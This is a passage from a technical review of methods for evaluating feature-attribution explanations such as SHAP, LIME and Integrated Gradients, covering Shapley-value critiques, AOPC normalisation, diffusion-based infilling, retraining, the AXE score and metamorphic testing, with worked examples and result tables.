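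A later paper by the same team, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), extends the result to models whose output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and to models with smooth derivatives. The failure therefore isn't limited to models with sudden jumps, but these examples were also built to show it.

### Changing the value function

The 2023 papers present these results as a case against Shapley values. By 2025, Létoffé and colleagues attribute the failures entirely to the value function and keep the Shapley formula. They thus concede much of what defenders of Shapley values would say, but switching to another standard value function doesn't solve the problem.

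Their example for the baseline version is a model that outputs 1 if x1 is 1 and 2·x2 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, even though x1 = 1 alone guarantees the output. A baseline of (0, 1) gives −1 and 0, which satisfies the relevance conditions. Létoffé and colleagues reject such baselines because v then never uses the model's output at x2 = 0, so the scores can't reflect everything that determines relevance.

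They propose two replacements. The simpler one replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the prediction being explained and 0 otherwise, then averages as before. They tested it on six decision trees from their earlier papers, with 112 possible inputs in total. The SHAP library ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version did so for none. However, this change can't help with a model that already outputs only 0 or 1, because it either leaves the outputs unchanged or swaps them. In the switch example it swaps them, so x3 would get −1/8 instead of 1/8.

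The other replacement sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature then gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding a feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel. For the switch, the scores become (1/2, 1/2, 0) at (1, 0, 1) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) at (1, 1, 1). *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proves the same result for two related scores.

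The guarantee comes with a loss of information about size and direction, because the new scores are never negative and always add up to 1, whatever the model's output. In the version of the cough-and-fever model where a cough adds 10 points, only the two symptoms together guarantee the output of 90, so each gets 1/2, and the method fails Compare-xAI's test of unequal importance. Létoffé and colleagues would not see this as a fault, because they require scores to stay the same when the other outputs change, as long as those outputs still differ from the prediction.

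These scores are also harder to compute. For a class of logic circuits where ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, the sufficiency-based ones are NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The team's software, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only against a sample of records. With continuous measurements, this check shares a weakness with estimating conditional Shapley values directly from data. If no other record matches the input on any feature, every feature counts as sufficient by itself, so all features get equal scores.

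*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that gives the top features the most weight. It concludes that the rankings have essentially no correlation. That conclusion is too strong, because the average overlap was close to zero for images of handwritten digits but 0.84 and 0.70 for the two decision trees. The comparison is also circular in the same way as measuring distance from exact Shapley values, since nuSHAP's ranking would score a perfect 1 against itself.

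### Two different questions

Another reply is that relevance and average contribution measure different things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings of "this feature doesn't matter". A feature might have no effect on the model's function, carry no extra information about the outcome, or have no causal effect on it. They argue for judging a method by the meaning it is intended to capture.

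By that standard, the switch example doesn't violate any of Shapley's axioms, since x3 changes v and so isn't a dummy. The dummy axiom requires only that dummies score zero, so a feature that scores zero needn't be a dummy. Raskutti and colleagues point out that positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they did for x1, and that no one has established how often this happens in practice.

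The score of 1/8 for x3 also contains some information. At (1, 0, 1), changing x1 to 0 changes the output to 1, but if x3 were 0, the output would stay at 0. The value of x3 therefore affects which changes would give a different result, even though x3 plays no part in guaranteeing the current one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an earlier paper in the series, rejects this kind of defence, arguing that an irrelevant feature has no role in setting or changing the prediction. That is true in the sense that changing the prediction never requires changing x3, but the current value of x3 still matters.

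The critics need three premises to count the failures as errors: that an explanation must identify what guarantees the prediction, that every possible combination of the other features counts, even those that never occur in real data, and that a score of zero must mean the feature is irrelevant in this sense. A person checking whether a safety system could ever give a different answer might accept all three, but someone asking why an applicant's risk is above average has little reason to accept the first.

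Defenders of Shapley values also have to assume that the reader wants the difference between this output and a reference output divided among the features, that the chosen reference is meaningful, and that the reader knows a zero can hide effects that cancel. Descriptions of Shapley values haven't always made that last point clear. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. This is true of features that never affect v, but readers could easily take it to apply to x3 in the switch example.

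The critics have therefore shown that ranking features by Shapley value doesn't rank them by logical relevance, but they haven't shown that the values are wrong as averages. Létoffé and colleagues go further in their 2026 overview and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions in publications that relied on SHAP. They are responding in part to a defence that cites SHAP's use in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations. They are right that popularity is weak evidence, but this criticism threatens a published conclusion only if the conclusion depended on reading the scores as relevance.

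### What the numbers mean to users

Both sides start from premises about what people want from an explanation. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) doubt that Shapley values provide it. They cite research showing that people usually explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. Shapley values contrast the prediction with the average output, which may not be the output for any real case. In the cough-and-fever model, the average risk is 20, but every patient has a risk of either 0 or 80.

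Choosing a real person as the baseline would fix that part of the problem. But each score would still average a feature's effect over many partly changed inputs, and someone asking for an explanation may care about only one of them.

People who want a different outcome may also draw the wrong conclusion from Shapley values. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Because this value is positive and x is above average, the person might conclude that increasing x would help, when it would lower the score. The sufficiency-based scores wouldn't help either, because they would give x a score of 1 with no indication of direction.

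Kumar and colleagues also show that Shapley values can hide large differences between features that interact. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. At the input (1, 10), the output is 10, and each feature's Shapley value is 5. But increasing the first feature by one doubles the output to 20, while increasing the second by one only raises it to 11. The equal split is correct for this v, because the average output stays at zero until both features are known. It is misleading only as a guide to how the output would change if a feature changed.

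Their remaining mathematical objections are about the choice of value function. One is that conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists. If the data for the original cough-and-fever model included a second, identical fever column, the cough's score would rise from 30 to 33.3 and each fever column would get 13.3, even though the model's predictions would be the same for every patient.

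Létoffé and colleagues attribute most of these earlier criticisms to the software rather than the theory. That doesn't fit the examples above, which all use exact Shapley values. A better answer is that in these examples the scores fail at tasks they weren't designed for, such as working out what people should change. Kumar and colleagues partly agree, since they accept Shapley values in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

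Users may not stay within those settings. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In a 2019 experiment, Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. More accurate estimates wouldn't correct such misunderstandings. A new value function might, if people found its scores easier to interpret, but both studies predate the sufficiency-based scores, so they couldn't test this.

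## Evaluation that uses neither reference values nor fixed patterns

Every test described so far requires someone to know part of the right answer in advance. When nobody does, as with most models trained on real data, evaluators often check an explanation against the model's behaviour or against the data. Researchers call these tests free of ground truth. Each still has a rule for what counts as a good explanation, and an explainer built on a different rule will score lower.

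### Changing the important features

Perturbation scores change the features that an explainer ranks highest and measure how far the output moves. A standard version works as follows:

1. Rank the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the first feature with a neutral value, such as a mask token in a text, and record how far the output falls.
3. Replace the second feature as well, then the third, and so on, recording the total fall each time.
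4. Average the recorded falls.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. In the notation of Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, slightly simplified, it is

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [ f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ]

where N is the number of features and x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the input after the first i features in the ranking have gone. When the most important features go first, the score is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. When the least important go first, it is called sufficiency, and lower is better.

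Suppose a model outputs 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4 and all four features equal 1. The correct ranking is x4, x2, x1, x3. Setting the features to zero one by one in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness, the average of these drops, is 0.75. The reverse order gives a sufficiency of 0.5.

AOPC depends only on the order of the features, so it can compare explainers with different units. XAI-Bench's faithfulness and monotonicity measures belong to the same family, as do PGI and PGU. PGI is the average absolute change in output after random changes to the top n features, and PGU is the same average for the least important features.

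The ranking with the best AOPC is the one that changes the output fastest as features are removed, and Shapley values don't always give that ranking. One example is the model 0.7·(x1 and x2) + 0.3·(x3 and x4), again with every feature equal to 1. Removing x1 lowers the output by 0.7, and removing x2 afterwards doesn't lower it further. The fastest order removes one feature from each pair first, which gives cumulative falls of 0.7, 1, 1 and 1 and an average, the AOPC score, of 0.925. With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 0.35 for x1 and x2 and 0.15 for x3 and x4. That ranking removes x1 and x2 first and scores only 0.85. An explainer that gives x1 and x2 equal scores, as symmetry requires, can't rank x3 between them.

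### Comparing AOPC across models

A perfect attribution can also get different scores on different models. Edin and colleagues compare the first linear model above with another, 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4. The true contributions score 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature. Interactions between features also change the limits, as the table shows for inputs where every feature is 1.

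| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7·(x1 or x2) + 0.3·(x3 or x4) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7·(x1 and x2) + 0.3·(x3 and x4) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

Trained language models differ just as much in their highest achievable AOPC score. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared AOPC across models, and they think some of those studies' findings may be misleading.

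Their remedy is to rescale each score:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding the two limits exactly requires trying all N! orders of the N features. Beam search is faster because it builds the orders one feature at a time and keeps only the B most promising at each step, which takes about B·N² runs of the model. Setting B to 5 was enough on most datasets, but a collection of news articles needed 1,000.

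Normalisation changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explainers. For comprehensiveness on the news articles, the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.25 for models and 0.90 for explainers. For a single input and model, normalisation subtracts and divides by the same numbers for every explainer, so their order can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs. Someone choosing an explainer for one model can therefore usually skip normalisation.

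A normalised score of 1 means that the explainer found the fastest order, so the standard is still AOPC's own. On the last model in the table, exact Shapley values would score (0.85 − 0.65)/(0.925 − 0.65) = 0.73, even though they contain no calculation error.

### Inputs that never occur in the data

A model needs some value in place of a removed feature, and that value carries information too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, give the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white ones. Setting pixels to zero turns them black, so "removing" parts of a black cat may make the classifier more confident. Half-blacked-out photographs are also unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the output could be caused by the missing feature or by the unfamiliar image.

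Changing what replaces the removed tokens can reverse the verdict on an explanation. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens that an explainer scored highest, replaced the others, and checked how much of the prediction survived. In their example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. To judge whether 79% is good, they repeated the procedure with 50 random sets of tokens. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats.

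Basu and Chakraborty ran the test twice, once deleting the other tokens and once replacing them with text from other examples. The table shows win rates for Llama 3.2, a small language model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Explainer | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced with text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |

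Attention does slightly better than random in the first column and worse in the second. On long film reviews, however, the same model's attention scores had a higher win rate with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and trusting them more when they agree.

They count an explainer as correct if it does better than chance under a given replacement. With deletion as the replacement, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explainer scored below 50%, which they call "anti-faithful". That label is too strong for 16 of the 18, which scored between 40% and 50%, close to random.

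#### Filling the gaps with a diffusion model

Zhu and colleagues try to make the altered images realistic. Their method, FUD, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps:

1. Keep the pixels that the explainer ranks highest and fill the rest with noise.
2. Let the diffusion model gradually turn the noise into plausible image content, while the kept pixels stay fixed.
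3. Once the image starts to look realistic to the model, after about 5% of the steps, also push the new content away from the class in question, using the classifier's own gradient. This is meant to stop the filling from supplying new evidence for that class.
4. Record the classifier's confidence, then repeat with fewer pixels kept.

If the explainer has found the pixels that matter, confidence in the prediction should stay high. The evaluation therefore tests whether the top-ranked pixels are enough to preserve the prediction in an image that is realistic according to the diffusion model.

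FUD's images were harder to tell from real ones than images from the standard deletion method. With a ResNet-50 classifier, a detector of unusual inputs had an AUROC of 0.897 on standard deletion's images and 0.686 on FUD's, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier's confidence also fell more steadily with FUD as pixels disappeared. On a scale where 1 means a fall at every step, Zhu and colleagues measured 0.22 for Integrated Gradients with standard deletion and 0.69 with FUD.

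The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the third step lowers confidence wherever there is new content, so the method itself partly causes the steady fall as the filled area grows. Checking whether FUD ranks explainers correctly would require a model with known attributions. FUD is also slow, taking a few seconds per image for each level of masking, whereas blacking out pixels is almost instant.

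#### Retraining the model

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train the model on them. A 2019 method called ROAR removes the top-ranked features from every image in the dataset, retrains the model, and treats a large loss of accuracy as a sign of a good explanation. By this measure, many popular explainers did no better than random.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace this partly to negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features that counted strongly against a class stay in the image, and the retrained model can learn from them. They propose keeping the top-ranked features instead, and fine-tuning only the model's last layer to save time. On three small image datasets, this ranked Integrated Gradients above two simpler gradient methods. They had expected that result from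 theory, and they count the match in the evaluation's favour. But on a larger network, Swin Transformer, Integrated Gradients was barely distinguishable from random, and they look for the fault in the explainer. Without a reference value, it is hard to tell whether the explainer or the evaluation failed.

Full retraining also judges an explanation by what the data contain rather than by what the original model uses. In the earlier example, the model returns x1, and x2 is always a copy of it. An explainer correctly ranks x1 first, but when ROAR removes x1, the retrained model uses x2 and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation looks worthless. Freezing all but the last layer limits this problem because the frozen layers can't learn to use x2.

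### AXE: predicting the model from its neighbours

Rawal and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their objection to measures that stay constant across different models is one of three principles they set for any evaluation:

- Local contextualization: the evaluation shouldn't always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
- Model relativism: it shouldn't always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
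- On-manifold evaluation: the score shouldn't depend on what the model does with inputs unlike the real data. (The "manifold" is the region where real data lie.)

PGI and PGU satisfy the first two but not the third. Rawal and colleagues add that these scores inherently favour certain explainers. For example, PGI measures how the output responds to random changes around an input, and LIME fits its linear model to nearly the same thing.

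Their alternative, AXE, asks whether the top features would help someone predict the model's output. It handles each record as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest absolute scores in that record's explanation.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar records in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the record from its outputs for those neighbours.

The AXE score is the share of records for which the prediction is right. A record must be excluded from its own neighbours, or k = 1 would always succeed, but the printed algorithm omits this condition. The idea comes from user studies in which explanations were useful when they helped people anticipate a model's behaviour.

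In one illustration, the model outputs 1 whenever x1 is positive, and the data form four clusters around (±2, ±2). For the point (2, 2), neighbours chosen by x1 all have the same output, so an explanation that ranks x1 first scores about 1.0. Neighbours chosen by x2 are split evenly, so an explanation that ranks x2 first scores about 0.5. PGI scores both explanations zero unless its random changes are large enough to make x1 negative, and changes that large often produce points between the clusters.

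Rawal and colleagues also scored the four conflicting explanations of the diabetes prediction described at the start. With n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP got 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. The scores are all multiples of one fifth, so each is probably the share of the five neighbours with the same prediction. If so, SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one neighbour, which is little reason to prefer one over the other.

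#### Detecting a hidden protected attribute

The main experiment uses manipulated models like the one in Compare-xAI. Their output depends only on race or gender for real records, but on one or two harmless "foil" features for the artificial records that LIME or SHAP generates. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from three datasets on credit and crime. They wrote one set of explanations that ranked the protected attribute first and other sets that ranked a foil first, then checked which set scored best on each measure.

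| Measure | Models where the honest explanation didn't score highest |
|---|---|
| AXE | 0 of 10 |
| PGI | 3 of 10 |
| PGU | 7 of 10 |

For the credit model designed to fool LIME, AXE gave the honest explanations a score of 1.000 and the foil explanations 0.680. PGI gave them 0.032 and 0.148, wrongly scoring the foil explanations higher. Rawal and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model built to mislead LIME and SHAP also misleads measures that rely on the same artificial inputs.

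However, the experiment suits AXE well. Each model uses a single feature on real records, so people who share that feature get the same decision and the neighbours are nearly always right. The team could also count errors only because it already knew the correct answer, that the protected attribute should rank first.

#### A feature the model ignores

AXE assumes that the features that predict the output are the ones that matter. This assumption fails when the model ignores a feature that is correlated with one it uses. In the copied-feature example, neighbours chosen by x2 have the same x1, and therefore the same output, so an explanation that ranks x2 first gets the same perfect score as the correct one.

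Weaker correlations cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose the model outputs 1 when x1 is positive, and x1 and x2 are Gaussian with mean 0 and correlation ρ. With plenty of data, a majority vote among neighbours chosen by x2 then predicts the output correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correlation between x1 and x2 | AXE if x1 ranks first | AXE if x2 ranks first |
|---|---|---|
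| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 95% |

The right explanation still scores highest in each row, but it can score lower than a wrong one when the model uses two features. For example, a lender's model might approve a couple when their combined income is above average. The dataset also has a column for household income, which is the sum of the two incomes, but the model doesn't use it. With n = 1, AXE gives 100% to an explanation that ranks household income first. If the two incomes are independent and follow the same normal distribution, AXE gives only 75% to an explanation that ranks either of them first.

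This ranking is suitable for helping people forecast decisions, because household income is the best single guide, but it is wrong for an auditor who needs to know which columns the model uses. Conditional and marginal value functions differ in the same way, and AXE behaves like the conditional kind.

The example also brings two of the principles into conflict. The 2026 paper says that evaluations should distinguish between models that make similar predictions by different means. But AXE uses only the data, the explanations and the model's predictions on the data. If one model uses x1 and another uses its copy, x2, their predictions are identical, so AXE must give any explanation the same score for both. The models' predictions differ only on inputs outside the data, and the third principle is to disregard such inputs.

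### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers face a similar problem when they can't tell whether a single output is correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes metamorphic testing, which instead checks a relation between the outputs of several runs. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3 but does know that a program should return the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3.

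The cough-and-fever model can be tested this way. An explainer should give the same scores whichever symptom the tree checks first, because the function is the same. The Saabas scores swap when the order changes, so the test reveals the defect without anyone having to decide what the scores should be. Unlike Compare-xAI's requirement that the scores be equal, this requirement is valid even when fever is more common than cough. It holds for all three value functions because v depends on the function and the data, not on how the tree is arranged. However, scores of (0, 0) for both trees would also pass.

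Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, apply the idea to groups of models that are about equally accurate, known as Rashomon sets. They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on ratings of red wine, and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then explained 50 test inputs with SHAP and LIME, shifted individual features by a fixed amount, and checked five relations:

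1. Shifting the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom-ranked one.
2. If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction.
3. If two models have different top features, each model is more sensitive to its own than the other model is.
4. Shifting a feature with a score near zero hardly changes the prediction or the explanation.
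5. The effects of shifting the top two features are in about the same ratio as their scores.

The table gives the violation rates. For the second and third relations, they cover only the pairs of models to which the relation applies.

| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Top against bottom | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| 2. Same top feature | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
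| 3. Different top features | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
| 4. Scores near zero | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 5. Proportions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

LIME does at least as well as SHAP on the first and fifth relations, but these relations favor LIME because they treat a slope, the change in output when a feature shifts by a fixed amount, as the correct measure of importance. For example, in the linear model 3·x1 + x2, where both features have a mean of 0, the input (0.1, 2) has marginal Shapley values of 0.3 and 2, so x2 ranks first. But shifting x1 changes the output three times as much as shifting x2 by the same amount, so the exact Shapley values violate both relations, while the slopes of 3 and 1 satisfy them. Some of SHAP's violations may therefore come from measuring a different quantity, not from errors.

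The second and third relations compare models, which a test on a single model can't do, but an uninformative explainer can pass them. If it named the same feature every time, the third relation would never apply, and the second would hold whenever the models responded in the same direction. LIME comes close to doing this. It named the same top feature for both models in 97% of the house-price pairs and almost all of the wine pairs. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates or LIME hides differences between the models.

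When SHAP did rank different features first for two models, the models' sensitivities rarely matched this difference. The third relation requires two comparisons to come out right, so chance alone would violate it 75% of the time, close to the observed 76% and 66%. Spieker and colleagues suggest that many of these differences come from the explainer and not the models. But Shapley values also depend on how far each feature is from its average, so two models can have different top features for reasons that a test of slopes doesn't measure.

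Compare-xAI's assertions apply to particular models, such as one for which the explainer should rank race first. Spieker and colleagues' relations can be tested on any trained model, but they are rules of thumb, and the team says a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explainer has failed. The relation between the two cough-and-fever trees is stricter because it follows from the definition of a Shapley value. An explainer that is supposed to compute Shapley values is faulty if it violates that relation by more than its sampling error.
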